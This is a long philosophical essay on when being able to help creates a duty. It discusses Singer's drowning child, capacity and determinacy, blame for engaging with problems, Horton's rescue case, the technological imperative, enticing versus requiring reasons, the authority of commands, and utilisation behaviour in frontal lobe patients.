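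Someone can agree that one ought to save the child in the pond and still reject Singer's principle, because narrower principles support the same verdict. These might apply only to emergencies, to people nearby, or to cases where nobody else can help. Singer replies that anyone who accepts impartiality can't discount a person for being far away. This reply is strong against someone who thinks distant people matter less, but weaker against someone who thinks that everyone matters equally and that different people have duties to different victims, as parents do to their own children.

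### Whether capacity creates the duty or selects who bears it

Millions of people could have helped the refugees. Singer considers a donor who reasons that if everyone in his position gave £5, the refugees would have enough, so he need give no more than £5. On Singer's figures the refugees were short of £399 million, which about 80 million such donors would have covered. If only eight million gave, they would raise £40 million, leaving a shortfall of £359 million. Singer points out that the donor's premise is about what would be enough *if* everyone gave, so it can't support a conclusion about what he owes when most people don't. Other people reduce his duty by giving, because that leaves less harm to prevent, but not merely by being able to give. In the same way, a passer-by owes a drowning child no less because other people have seen her and are doing nothing.

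This still leaves the question of who should go first, since a beach full of people can't all swim out to the same child. The political philosopher David Miller discusses one answer, the capacity principle. Ballivian (2019) reports in *The Capacity to Aid* that this principle assigns responsibility for remedying a bad situation according to each agent's ability to do so. The strongest swimmer on the beach would then have the greatest responsibility to save the child.

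Miller objects that "capacity" combines two factors, how effective a person's help would be and how much they would sacrifice by helping, which can favour different people. Suppose Ana has a 95 per cent chance of reaching the child in time, but she is recovering from surgery and the swim would probably damage her shoulder permanently. Ben has a 90 per cent chance and would only get wet. We can't use the capacity principle to choose between them until we decide how much extra risk to the child would be justified to spare Ana's shoulder.

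Ballivian takes the principle to imply that a greater capacity makes an obligation stronger, but choosing the best rescuer doesn't require this. If the strongest swimmer refuses to go, the next strongest must, although she swims no better than before. That makes sense if the child's danger gives everyone able to help a duty to see that the child is saved, and their relative abilities determine who should act. It would be puzzling if the strongest swimmer's ability had created the duty, because he still has that ability.

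The view that ability creates duties is more plausible when only one person is able to help. If a passenger collapses on an aeroplane with one doctor on board, the doctor's training explains why she must get up rather than the accountant sitting beside her. But the reason anyone must get up is that the passenger has collapsed. If he were only asleep, the doctor would have the same training but no duty to get up.

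Miller's *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007) treats capacity as one of six factors that can single someone out as responsible for helping. Dzah, in a thesis on Miller's theory, lists them as causal responsibility, moral responsibility, capacity, community, outcome responsibility and benefit. If a man who can't swim pushes a child off a pier, a stranger who can swim has to go in after her because the stranger is able to save her. But the man should pay for the stranger's ruined watch afterwards, partly because he is to blame.

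*Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent* (2024) adapts Miller's theory to argue that wealthy people must help deal with poverty and environmental damage. It gives three grounds: the situation is morally unacceptable, the affluent are able to put it right, and they have a special relationship to it. Singer's argument doesn't require a special relationship, since the man at the pond has none to the child. Adding one helps explain why the duty falls on the affluent, but it also lets them dispute the duty by disputing their part in the problem.

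### Whether noticing changes what is owed

People judge those who ignore a visible victim more harshly than those who ignore distant poverty, even though being seen doesn't put a victim in greater danger. Peter Unger compares two cases in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). In one, a driver comes across a man with a badly cut leg. Taking him to hospital would ruin the leather seats of the driver's vintage car, which would cost more than $5,000 to repair, so the driver leaves and the man loses his leg. In the other, someone gets a letter from UNICEF, correctly believes that sending $100 would save more than thirty children, and throws the letter away. Most people condemn the driver far more severely, although helping would have cost him fifty times as much and saved a leg instead of thirty lives.

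Unger thinks this reaction distorts our basic values. On his view, we respond strongly to the man's need because it is conspicuous and don't respond that way to the children's greater need, but conspicuousness has no moral importance. His figure for UNICEF was much too optimistic, since charity evaluators have more recently put the cost of saving a life at several thousand dollars. But the comparison still holds if the requested donation is $5,000, because the donor could then save a life for the same amount the driver would pay to save a leg.

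Frances Kamm thinks such comparisons change too many things at once. In her pair of cases, only one person can save a drowning child, and the only way to do it is to put $500 into a machine that operates rescue equipment. The child is nearby in one case and far away in the other. The duty to the nearby child still seems stronger to Kamm, and she argues that proximity can matter in itself. Someone who shares her judgement has some evidence for that conclusion. Unger would reply that the judgement is still distorted and that her cases only isolate the distortion more carefully, because a habit of responding to people nearby could easily persist even when distance makes no difference to the victim.

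In a 2001 reply to Kamm, Violetta Igneski proposes that determinacy matters rather than distance. A rescue is determinate when a particular person needs help and it is clear what a particular agent has to do. She thinks the duty to rescue is then strict, whereas the general duty to aid people in need leaves some choice about whom to help, when and how much.

Determinacy and conspicuousness usually occur together, but not always. Suppose a woman receives a misdirected email containing a hospital spreadsheet, and one line shows that a stranger 300 miles away will be given ten times the correct dose of a drug tomorrow. The line doesn't stand out and she can't see the patient, but once she understands what it means, she plainly has to alert the hospital. Now suppose a man watches a televised famine appeal full of close-ups of hungry children. Their need is highly conspicuous, yet most people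 would think he may give to a different charity. Igneski's distinction fits both judgements better than distance or conspicuousness does.

It is harder to see why determinacy should affect what we owe. A charity could make every donor's rescue determinate by assigning each donor one named child whom nobody else would help, but this wouldn't change how much the children need or how much the donors can afford. Determinate rescues may seem special partly because they are rare, so a strict duty to perform them leaves people free to live their own lives. Someone who passed a different drowning child every morning would face a determinate rescue each time, and would soon be giving up as much as Singer asks of his readers. Singer accepts that his principle is this demanding, but thinks this counts against our ordinary standards of behaviour rather than against the principle.

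Noticing matters in a more modest way. It would be unfair to blame a passer-by who hasn't seen the child and had no reason to look. But once he has heard splashing and screams, he can't excuse himself by putting on his headphones, just as the landlord with the gas leak couldn't excuse himself by leaving a letter unopened. Singer's principle can explain this, because a glance takes almost no effort and might save a life. The principle doesn't require him to search every pond in the county, which would take up his days and probably find nobody.

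### Blame for problems that people touch

Many people seem to think that anyone who observes or interacts with a problem can be blamed for it. The 2015 essay *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics* describes and rejects this belief. Its name alludes to the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, which the essay simplifies as the claim that a particle has no definite spin until someone looks at it. Rathi (2026), in *Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics*, attributes the essay to Jai Dhyani.

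In 2010 New York City chose at random which homeless applicants to admit to a programme called Homebase, and tracked those it turned away as a control group. *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics* says that the programme was still helping as many people as it could. But the Manhattan borough president demanded that the city stop the experiment, and accused it of treating vulnerable people as guinea pigs. In 2012 BBH Labs, a marketing firm, paid 13 homeless volunteers in Austin $20 a day, plus any donations they collected, to carry Wi-Fi hotspots at a festival. The firm was scorned for this, although almost everyone else had done nothing for Austin's homeless people that day and was not criticised. PETA, an animal rights group, caused similar outrage when it offered to pay the water bills of Detroit families who agreed to go vegan for a month.

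The essay is right that noticing a problem doesn't make it worse. Blaming people as if it did also gives them a motive to keep away from problems. Rathi cites Elias Kunnas, who uses the term "Copenhagen trap" for any situation in which acting creates liability and failing to act does not. An official who remembers the Homebase affair may decide never to check whether a programme works, since nobody will accuse her of experimenting if she doesn't keep a record of the people she turns away.

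But the essay treats observing a problem and doing business with its victims as much the same thing. Reading about Detroit's water bills changes nothing for the people who owe them. Offering to pay a family's bill if they change their diet is a bargain with people who have few alternatives, and it is reasonable to ask whether the terms are fair. A man on a riverbank might demand £10,000 before throwing a rope to a drowning swimmer. If the swimmer agrees and survives, he is better off than with a bystander who refused to help at any price. The man with the rope is perhaps no worse than that bystander, but he ought to have thrown it for nothing.

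### How a new option can make an old one wrong

The essay relies on a thought that seems hard to deny, that someone who helps a little can't deserve more blame than someone who doesn't help at all. A case from Joe Horton puts pressure on it. Theron Pummer describes the case in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, a 2019 reply to Horton. Two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, save one child at the cost of both your arms, or save both children at the same cost. Horton finds two claims plausible:

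1. You may do nothing, because saving the children would require such a great sacrifice.
2. It would be wrong to save only one, because saving both would cost you no more.

Suppose you dislike one of the children and would give up your arms to save the other, but not to save both. If saving one is wrong and saving neither is permissible, it seems you ought to save neither. Hardly anyone can believe this, since a child would die so that you could avoid doing wrong.

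Edward, who criticises Horton's treatment of the problem, points out that the two claims entail this conclusion only with a further premise. A natural candidate is that if you are going to take either a wrong option or a permissible one, you ought to take the permissible one. This sounds obvious, and it usually gives the right answer because wrong options are usually worse than permissible ones. But in Horton's case, the wrong option saves a life and the permissible one doesn't.

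Horton's own solution qualifies the claim that you may do nothing. The loss of your arms justifies doing nothing only if you are unwilling to lose them. If you would give them up for one child, you can't cite their loss as your excuse for not saving both, so you ought to save both. Oddly, this gives a partly generous person a stricter duty than a selfish one, though perhaps she also has less of an excuse.

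Pummer accepts both claims but rejects the inference. He holds that you ought to save both children or neither, and that saving only one is wrong. But given that you aren't going to save both, you may save one or neither. This permission is conditional, so saving only one is still wrong when you could have saved both. The permission does mean that someone watching has no reason to tell you to walk away. This seems the better solution because it explains why saving only one is wrong without recommending that both children die.

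The case also shows how adding an option changes which of the others are permissible:

| Options | Permissible |
|---|---|
| Do nothing, save one | Either |
| Do nothing, save both | Either |
| Save one, save both | Save both |
| Do nothing, save one, save both | Do nothing or save both |

Saving one child is heroic when it is the only rescue possible. Saving only that child becomes wrong when you can save the second child too, although you have learned nothing new about the first child or about what the rescue would do to your arms. These permissions satisfy the consistency condition that Sen's tea-drinking guest violated, because any option permissible in the full set remains permissible in any smaller set that includes it. But no single ranking from best to worst could produce them, because doing nothing would have to tie with saving one and also with saving both, while saving both ranked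 above saving one. Permissibility here depends on both how much good an act does and how much it would be fair to demand of the agent.

The extra option has this effect because of what it would achieve. If the third option were to save one child and wave a flag, adding it wouldn't make it wrong to save one child without waving a flag. The second child's death counts against saving only the first.

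Someone who helps a little can therefore act wrongly in a case where someone who did nothing would not. This is a problem for the argument of *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics*, but it doesn't justify most of the blame the essay describes. The judgment that it is wrong to save only one child depends on the second rescue requiring no further sacrifice. If Homebase had no more places, it could not have helped anyone else at the same cost. PETA could have paid the water bills unconditionally, but it would have given up the month of veganism it wanted in return. PETA's critics need to show that it should have made that sacrifice, and that their objection doesn't apply equally to everyone who paid nothing.

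### The technological imperative

New technologies give many people options that nobody had before. Some writers have claimed that people must or will take these options, an idea known as the technological imperative. Hasan Ozbekhan, who worked on planning at the System Development Corporation in California, summed it up as "'can' implies 'ought'" in the subtitle of *The Triumph of Technology* (1967). He did not endorse the idea, and argued instead for "normative planning", in which planners set norms and assess what is feasible in light of them, so that expediency no longer governs policy.

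In an essay on technological determinism that cites Ozbekhan, Chandler (1995) distinguishes three versions of the doctrine: if a technology makes an action possible, people ought to take it, must take it for practical reasons, or inevitably will take it in time. One can add a psychological version, that people find such possibilities very tempting. Chandler quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who called technological possibilities "irresistible to man", and the French politician Jacques Soustelle, who said of the atomic bomb, "Since it was possible, it was necessary." Soustelle's remark sounds weightier than it is because "necessary" could mean any of these things.

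As a prediction, the claim is often false. Airlines withdrew Concorde in 2003 and went back to slower aircraft. A believer could answer that supersonic passenger flights will return one day, but without a deadline no evidence could refute that prediction. Michael Shallis, whom Chandler quotes, gives a weaker counterexample, that the Chinese discovered gunpowder but chose not to develop the gun. The earliest known guns are in fact Chinese. Chandler also reports the worry that belief in unstoppable technology can be self-fulfilling, because people who think they can't influence a development don't try.

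The psychological claim is more plausible. Engineers pursue problems because they find them "technically sweet", and Arnold Pacey describes the lure of always aiming for the greatest technical feat now available. But people can resist temptation, and knowing that engineers will find a weapon fascinating to build seems a reason to supervise them more closely. The practical "must" is a claim about costs. Giving up nuclear power may be very expensive once a country depends on it, though Chandler notes that a government with the political will could do so.

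The claim that being able to do something creates a duty to do it fails as a general rule, since a man who could let down his neighbours' tyres has no duty to do so. But there is some truth in it. If a cheap new vaccine would prevent thousands of deaths, Singer's principle implies that people who can supply it ought to do so. That obligation comes from the deaths the vaccine would prevent and its low cost, so it doesn't extend to supplying a new nerve gas that is just as cheap to make.

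In medicine, people easily move between these claims. Hofmann (2002), in *Is There a Technological Imperative in Health Care?*, finds many descriptions of the technological imperative in the literature and says that only some deserve attention, including the idea that technology reduces our responsibility for what we do. In *Too much technology*, a 2015 article in the *BMJ*, he lists beliefs that encourage doctors and patients to use more technology than they need: that new is better than old, that advanced is better than simple, and that it is always better to know and to detect a disease early. If a doctor doesn't order a scan, patients may conclude that she doesn't care about them.

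Suppose a hospital offers a new scan to 1,000 people who feel well. Five of them have a fatal disease that early treatment would cure, and the scan finds all five. Another 95 have growths that look suspicious on the scan but would never have caused trouble. If surgeons operate on all 100, and one operation in 20 causes serious harm, the hospital saves five lives and seriously harms about five people, nearly all of whom needed no operation. About 90 others also have surgery they didn't need. The fact that the scan is available doesn't settle whether this is worth it.

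A patient's gratitude doesn't show that a scan was useful. After a successful operation, someone with a harmless growth will probably feel as grateful as someone whose growth would have been fatal, and both may tell their friends to have the scan. Hofmann observes that people who have had too much treatment are happy to have been "saved", while those who missed out on a technology make the headlines. A doctor may therefore expect thanks for ordering a scan and blame for leaving one out, whatever the scan is likely to achieve. This helps explain why hospitals use their scanners so much, but they are still responsible for the patients they harm, because they could have decided not to offer the scan.

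## What makes an action required rather than merely attractive

A person can have a good reason to do something without having to do it. Someone who feels well and turns down a hospital's new scan has usually done nothing wrong, even if the scan would probably have done him some good. Metz (2018), in *Reasons and Oughts*, illustrates this with two choices. In one, you decide not to go to the theatre, although you have seen every film in town and an interesting play is on for one night only. In the other, you stay at home to watch television, although you have promised to meet a friend for lunch. You act against the stronger reason in both cases. You are plainly at fault for missing the lunch, but it is doubtful whether anyone could seriously criticise you for missing the play.

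### Reasons that entice

Dancy (2004), in *Enticing reasons*, explains the difference by distinguishing kinds of reason. Your promise gives you a peremptory reason, which can make it true that you ought to act. The play gives you only an enticing reason. Enticing reasons concern what would be fun, exciting or pleasant, and Dancy holds that they never lead to an "ought", however strong they are. If you have only enticing reasons to do something, you can do it, but "one has the right not to".

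An enticing reason differs from a soliciting affordance. A diner's enticing reason to eat an eclair is that he would enjoy it. A wax eclair might look just as inviting, but he would have no enticing reason to bite into it.

In his *Introduction* to a volume of essays on Dancy, Hooker (2013) reports that Margaret Little defends Dancy's idea by comparing actions with emotions. An insult may justify anger, but staying calm needs no justification. Little thinks some reasons for action work the same way, in that they "invite, as it were, rather than tell you what to do".

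In *Not So Enticing Reasons*, Robertson (2008) argues that there are no enticing reasons, Dancy's term for reasons that make an action attractive but never required. Metz sets out one of Robertson's objections. If the pleasantness of your favourite pasta can only entice you to eat it, the unpleasantness of drinking paint should only put you off drinking it. But someone with nothing to gain from drinking paint surely ought not to drink it. Dancy could say that pain gives peremptory reasons, which can lead to an "ought", and pleasure gives enticing ones, but he would then have to explain why they differ. He can't simply define enticing reasons as those that never lead to an "ought", because the distinction was meant to explain why some reasons do and others don't.

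Pleasure also seems to bear on what people ought to do. Suppose a woman has free tickets for two concerts on the same evening and would enjoy the Schubert far more than the Liszt. A friend who tells her that she ought to go to the Schubert is giving good advice, but he wouldn't accuse her of a failing if she went to the Liszt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on weighing reasons distinguishes an "ought" that picks out the best permissible option from one that states a requirement. Perhaps you ought to send your mother flowers on her birthday, though you are required to send only a card. Robertson seems right that enticing reasons bear on which option is best, but Dancy can still be right that they don't create requirements.

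R. Jay Wallace argues that the difference depends on whether anyone has a claim on you. The friend you left waiting at the restaurant had a claim to your company, and can resent your absence in a way that a stranger can't. Nobody has such a claim in the case of the play. This account explains promises well, but it doesn't explain why you ought not to drink the paint, because drinking it would wrong nobody else.

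### The power to justify and the power to require

Gert (2003), in *Requiring and justifying*, proposes that a reason has two strengths. Its justifying strength is its power to make an otherwise irrational action rational. Its requiring strength is its power to make it irrational not to take an otherwise optional action.

*Normativity of Reasons* (Suikkanen, 2004) describes Gert's most frequent example. You could save 40 children from starvation and illness by smuggling food and medicine through a war zone. Their need is great enough to make it rational for you to risk your life. Suppose you could instead give $200 to a charity and have the same chance of saving 40 children. If you kept the money, people might call you selfish, but most wouldn't call you irrational.

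Both judgements are hard to explain if the children's need has only one strength. If going and staying are both rational because the reasons are roughly equal, the children's need is about as strong a reason as the risk to your life. If giving and keeping $200 are both rational for the same reason, the children's need is also about as strong as your reason to keep the money. But then the risk to your life would be about as strong a reason as $200, which is absurd. Gert concludes that the children's need can justify a great deal while requiring little. His claim is about rationality, so he can agree with Singer that keeping the money is morally wrong.

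The same distinction can apply to what morality permits. Suppose a stranger is drowning off a rocky beach, and a woman on the shore could reach him only by making a dangerous swim. The numbers below are invented because nobody knows how to measure such strengths.

| Reason | Justifying strength | Requiring strength |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's need, for rescuing him | 8 | 2 |
| The risk to the woman, for refraining | 6 | 6 |

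Tucker (2020), in *The Dual Scale Model of Weighing Reasons*, argues that we need two comparisons to reach a verdict:

1. To find out whether she may rescue him, compare the justifying strength of his need with the requiring strength of the risk. Since 8 is more than 6, rescuing him is permissible.
2. To find out whether she may refrain, compare the justifying strength of the risk with the requiring strength of his need. Since 6 is more than 2, refraining is permissible.
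3. An action is required if it is permissible and the alternative is not. Both actions are permissible here, so neither is required.

If each reason had only one strength, a person deciding whether to go and help someone at some risk to herself would have a choice only when the need and the risk were equally strong reasons. With the need at 8 and the risk at 6, she would have to go, and with the need at 2, she would have to stay. Any small addition to either side would also break an exact tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a child in a burning building whom you may leave there because saving her would burn you severely. If the child is also holding a small dog, you have more reason to go in, but you still don't have to.

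Changing the numbers for the drowning stranger shows what each strength does:

| Situation | Need: justifying, requiring | Risk: justifying, requiring | May she act? | May she refrain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stranger, dangerous swim | 8, 2 | 6, 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Two strangers, dangerous swim | 16, 4 | 6, 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody in the water, dangerous swim | 0, 0 | 6, 6 | No | Yes |
| One stranger, a rope to throw | 8, 2 | 1, 1 | Yes | No |

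Nothing justifies the risk of entering the water if nobody is in it. If someone is drowning and a rope makes the risk of rescuing him too small to justify leaving him, the rescue is required. Suikkanen uses a similar case against Gert. If someone refused to throw a rope to a drowning person who was pleading for help, we might wonder whether his mind was working properly. Suikkanen concludes that the needs of others can also make demands on our rationality. Gert accepts that these needs have some requiring strength but thinks it is much weaker than their justifying strength.

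The rope is an available option, but it has no strength of its own in the table. It changes what the woman has to do by reducing the risk from 6 to 1. If it were too short to reach the stranger, she would see it just as clearly but would still be free to stay on the beach.

Neither justifying nor requiring strength quite describes what makes an option attractive. Metz points out that eating a banana because it is tasty needs no justification when there is nothing against eating it. The taste recommends eating the banana without requiring it or making an otherwise irrational act rational. Some philosophers therefore add a third strength, which Little and others call commending. Daniel Muñoz tries to do without it by ranking options according to the requiring strength in their favour. On the invented numbers, his rule would rank refraining above the rescue, by 6 to 2. He could answer that a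 risk to oneself has little requiring strength in morality, however much it has in prudence. That would restore the ranking most people expect, but it shows how much the ranking depends on the numbers one starts with.

Tucker separates how much weight a reason has from how to weigh it against other reasons. Singer could use both comparisons and insist that the stranger's need has a requiring strength far above 2. Berker, in *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits*, rejects the distinction between the two kinds of weight. He argues that we can't define a reason's weight by the overall verdicts it helps to produce, and that the proposed rules for combining the two weights have highly implausible results. If he is right, the table reproduces our verdicts about rescues without explaining them.

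### What a command adds

An order can require an action that has nothing attractive about it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart analysed how in a 1982 essay on commands, published in Spanish as *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad* (1997). A command is meant to give what he called a content-independent reason, which is a reason to act because someone gave the order, whatever the merits of the action. A sergeant might order a recruit to dig a trench, polish his boots or stand beside a gate, and he means the recruit to treat each order as a reason to obey. Noam Gur says the idea has become standard among legal theorists since Joseph Raz adopted it, though they disagree about whether it captures how law gives people reasons.

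Raz thinks a valid order also gives an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Metz describes Raz's example of Jeremy, a soldier whose superior orders him to requisition a citizen's car. Suppose the order counts for 5, Jeremy's doubt that the army needs the car counts for 4, and his dislike of the task counts for 3. If he weighed all three, he would refuse by 7 to 5. If the order excludes his doubt and dislike, he should take the car. His doubt and dislike keep their strength, so he may reasonably regret taking the car, but he should not act on them.

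Raz argues that it can be rational to set good reasons aside and obey an authority. On his account, an authority is legitimate when obeying it lets people follow their existing reasons more successfully than they would by judging for themselves. If a soldier's commanders know where vehicles are needed and he doesn't, he will do better by obeying. He would lose that advantage if he reconsidered every order based on what he happened to know.

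Raz's Jeremy admits that he would refuse an order to commit an atrocity. Metz takes this to show that ordinary reasons can outweigh exclusionary ones. A defender of Raz could reply that orders have a limited scope, so that this one excludes Jeremy's doubts about military need but not the wrongness of killing civilians. But it is hard to define the scope without mentioning weight. An order to take someone's car presumably excludes the fact that the owner will be late for work. If he would lose his job and his family would be left destitute, that seems harder to exclude, though it too is a harm to him from losing the car. Perhaps an order excludes such reasons only up to a certain weight.

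Daniel Whiting raises a different problem. He thinks people can act for a reason, but can't use a further reason to choose which reason to act on. Sophie Keeling replies that we have as much control over which reasons we act on as over our beliefs, which we already assess as rational or irrational. Even if Whiting is right, we could still say that an order gives Jeremy a reason not to reopen the question of whether to take the car. This is a reason about how to deliberate, and it would have much the same effect as a reason about which reasons to act on.

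A visible option has neither of the features that Hart and Raz describe. Suppose Jeremy has no orders and notices a car with the key in the ignition. Any reason he has to take it depends on what taking it would achieve, so that reason isn't content-independent. Seeing the key also gives him no reason to disregard the owner's rights. If his superior had told him to take the first car he saw, seeing this one would settle which car he had to take, but only because of the order.

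An order from someone without authority doesn't in itself give a reason to act or exclude reasons not to. If a man in a hired costume tells Jeremy to take the car, the order may still draw Jeremy's attention to another reason, for example if the man is right that floodwater is about to reach the car. If the man has a gun, Jeremy has a reason to do almost anything he demands, but the reason is that Jeremy may otherwise be shot. That reason disappears if the gun turns out to be a toy, and meanwhile Jeremy is free to weigh the danger of obeying against that of running away. So an order binds only if the speaker is entitled to give it. Armies settle who is entitled by rank, and developers of AI systems do so by ranking the sources of instructions. Some philosophers trace all such authority to the demands that people can legitimately make on one another.

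### Commands, requests, recommendations, offers and permissions

People often use similar words to do different things. Suppose a nurse is due to work on Friday, and her manager, who is entitled to decide who works when, says one of the following to her:

| Kind of utterance | What the manager says | What changes for the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Command | "Take Friday off." | She has to stay away, and her wish to come in no longer justifies coming in. |
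| Request | "Could you take Friday off, as a favour to me?" | She has a new reason to stay away, but she may say no. |
| Recommendation | "I'd take Friday off if I were you." | She has evidence about reasons she may already have. |
| Offer | "I'll work your Friday shift if you like." | She can hand over the shift by accepting, and until she does she still has to work it. |
| Permission | "You may take Friday off." | She no longer has to come in, but she still may. |

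A request is more like a command than it seems, because it also gives someone a reason to act. If a manager asks an employee to work Thursday instead of Friday, his asking gives her some reason to agree. But she is still free to consider how tired she is, or how much she needs Friday's pay, and to refuse. Little compares enticing reasons with requests because both can give someone a good reason to act without requiring it.

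A recommendation based on a mistake gives an employee no reason to follow it, as when a colleague advises her to catch the 8.40 train to a cancelled meeting. But if her manager orders her to take Friday off because he wrongly thinks she is exhausted, the order normally still binds her, though she can point out the mistake and ask him to withdraw it.

When a manager offers to take responsibility for an employee's Friday shift, he gives her an option she didn't have before. She may have an excellent reason to accept, such as her sister's wedding, but the offer didn't create that reason. If she has no use for a free Friday, she can decline without explaining herself, although it would be polite to thank him.

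Permission removes a barrier to acting but doesn't give a reason to act. Suikkanen reports that Gert makes a similar point about consent, which can justify an act that would otherwise be immoral but can't make it morally required. A patient's consent permits the surgeon to operate, but if she then discovers that he is healthy, his consent gives her no reason to go ahead.

A host who says "You may have tea or coffee" widens a guest's choice. If the guest thinks it rude to help himself to either drink, he can only have nothing until the host speaks. Afterwards he can have tea, coffee or nothing, though usually not both drinks. "You must have tea or coffee" would rule out having nothing. The host's permission doesn't favour tea over coffee or either of them over nothing, and a guest who dislikes both has no more reason to drink one than he had before.

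The word "or" behaves oddly here. Write P for "it is permissible that", T for the guest's having tea and C for his having coffee. People naturally take the host's remark to allow each drink:

P(T or C) → P(T) and P(C)

But standard deontic logic, the formal study of permission and obligation, also accepts that if tea is permissible, then tea or anything else is permissible:

P(T) → P(T or C)

Together these rules imply that a guest who may have tea may also have coffee. If C stood for stealing the silver, they would imply that he may steal it. Logicians call this the problem of free choice permission. One common solution keeps the second rule and treats the first as something hearers infer from the host's choice of words, since someone willing to serve only tea would normally have mentioned only tea. Whether the first is a rule or an inference, the guest learns what he may do and must still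 decide whether to do it.

### Whether a slight attraction can decide a case

Someone could object that this leaves too much freedom. If a rational agent must always do what she has most reason to do, even a slight attraction will determine what she must do whenever her other reasons are evenly balanced. Enticing reasons would then sometimes require action, at least rationally. A woman who can't choose between a career in philosophy and a career in law would have to choose philosophy if it paid $100 a year more.

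Ruth Chang answers that the careers aren't equally good. If they were, the extra $100 would make philosophy better. It doesn't seem to, so the careers are neither equal nor is one better than the other. Chang calls them "on a par". This is one form of incommensurable value, which means that we can't compare the options precisely. On her view, a small improvement to one option need not make it the one to choose.

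The freedom to choose either career can leave the woman worse off. Suppose she gives up a philosophy job that pays the extra $100 a year to go into law, and later gives up law for philosophy at the original salary. Each exchange looks permissible by itself, but she ends up back in the career she first rejected, earning $100 a year less. A defender of parity can reply that a rational person takes account of what she has already turned down. It would be foolish to plan both exchanges from the start, but moving back may make perfect sense if she has come to dislike law.

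Parity doesn't explain every optional choice. Suffering severe burns to rescue a child seems morally better than standing by, not just on a par with it, yet standing by is permissible. In *Fitting the view into the contemporary debate*, a chapter of *Brute Rationality*, Gert denies that a person must always act on the stronger of two opposed reasons, even if nothing else is relevant. He holds this whether "stronger" refers to justifying strength or requiring strength. If the extra $100 has some power to justify choosing philosophy but almost none to require it, choosing law remains rational.

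In *Perform a Justified Option*, Gert (2014) argues against Douglas Portmore's attempt to explain why we have so many rational options while keeping the rule that people should do what they have most reason to do. Sergio Tenenbaum worries that reasons that justify more than they require would let people switch between options arbitrarily. Suikkanen thinks Gert is too lenient about benefits. Under the principle Suikkanen discusses, an act is irrational only if it risks harming the agent and isn't likely to prevent as great a harm, or bring as great a benefit, to anyone. But we would question the rationality of a man who wouldn't sign a form to collect a £10,000 legacy, even though he would only be missing a benefit.

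The objection is most convincing when the options differ in a single respect. A shopper who wants one tin of tomatoes finds two that are identical except that one is 10p cheaper. The tins can be compared directly, and it would be odd to pay more for no reason. But the price decides the case. If both tins cost the same and one is at eye level, she may well take that one because she sees it first. She needed a tin and either would do, so neither choice would be a mistake.

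## How attention and opportunity shape human choices

A shopper choosing between two identical tins loses nothing by taking the one at eye level. Being easy to see or reach would matter more if it also led people to take things that were worse for them or that they had no use for. Feeling that they should take an option would then be a poor guide to whether they had good reason to. The most extreme cases of this behavior come from neurology.

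### Utilisation behaviour

In *'Utilization behaviour' and its relation to lesions of the frontal lobes* (1983), the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients with frontal lobe damage who used objects merely because they were within reach. A patient given a carafe of water and a glass, with no instructions, would fill the glass and drink. Lhermitte wrote that for these patients an object "implies the order to grasp and use" it.

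He thought that the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the brain, respond to what a person sees and touches by preparing actions, and that the frontal lobes normally inhibit those actions. Damage to the frontal lobes removes the inhibition. If he was right, healthy people's brains also prepare an action when they see a glass, and they don't drink from every glass because their frontal lobes inhibit it.

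Lhermitte's method allows a simpler explanation. A patient whose doctor silently hands him a glass may think the doctor wants him to use it, much as employees read a default as a recommendation. In *The origins of utilisation behaviour*, Shallice, Burgess and colleagues (1989) avoided this problem by giving a patient other tasks without drawing his attention to the objects nearby. The patient still picked up the objects and used them, mostly in the brief intervals between tasks. They called this "incidental" utilisation, as opposed to the "induced" kind that occurs only with Lhermitte's procedure.

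They also explained the behaviour differently, in a theory that Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone (2014) summarise in *Utilization Behavior*. The sight of scissors activates a learned routine for cutting, and routines compete by inhibiting one another. A supervisory system intervenes when no routine clearly dominates or the situation is unfamiliar. If that system is damaged, the patient carries out the routine with the strongest trigger, unless he is already busy with something else. This fits the patient who used objects mainly between tasks. It also suggests that a healthy person at a desk may leave the scissors alone because she is occupied with her letter, without having to resist them.

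We can't decide between these explanations from case reports, partly because the patients' injuries were so extensive. Chapados Noreau (2014) points out in *Frontal cortical lesions and their effect on the control of memory retrieval* that the five patients whose brain damage Lhermitte described had injuries extending well beyond the frontal cortex, including to structures deep in the brain. Case reports also don't show how often healthy people do the same thing.

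She and Michael Petrides compared 20 patients with damage only to the frontal cortex and the tissue just beneath it, 16 with damage to the temporal lobe, and 20 healthy people. The examiner put six sets of objects in front of each person for 30 seconds each, without speaking. One person in each group showed utilisation behaviour. The healthy one ignored the test objects, but took a tissue from the desk behind the examiner, wiped the laptop screen with it and threw it away. Merely picking up or fiddling with an object was much more common. Thirteen of the frontal patients did it, as did eight of the temporal patients and eight of the healthy people. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

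However, the groups were small. If one in ten frontal patients behaved as Lhermitte described, a group of 20 would contain at most one case about 40 per cent of the time. The patients had also had an average of nearly eight years to recover, and the examiner knew who was in which group. But Ennio De Renzi and his colleagues had found only two cases among 52 frontal patients, so the behaviour seems to be rare when damage is mainly frontal.

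How often the behaviour appears also depends on the test. Iaccarino and colleagues describe a study by Jérémy Besnard's group that included 30 patients with frontal damage. None of them used the objects under Shallice's procedure, three did under Lhermitte's, and twelve did when the examiner uncovered objects while the patient was describing an everyday activity. In frontotemporal dementia, which damages the brain more widely, one study found the behaviour in 78 per cent of patients, but another team never saw it.

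The behaviour does exist, so a person can carry out a skilled action in response to an object without any apparent purpose. But it is weak evidence that healthy people are constantly suppressing such actions. Iaccarino and colleagues add that the patients notice no mismatch between what they did and what they intended, and will say that they *wanted* to do it. At least in these patients, sincerely feeling that they wanted to use an object is no sign that they had any reason to use it.

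### Handles and hands

The psychologists Mike Tucker and Rob Ellis looked for a milder effect in healthy people. In *On the relations between seen objects and components of potential actions* (1998), they showed participants photographs of graspable objects, such as a frying pan, and asked them to press a left or right key as fast as possible to indicate whether each object was upright or upside down. Participants responded faster when the handle pointed to the same side as the correct key, even though its direction was irrelevant to the question. Tucker and Ellis concluded that seeing an object automatically readies parts of the actions it affords, before the person intends to do anything with it.

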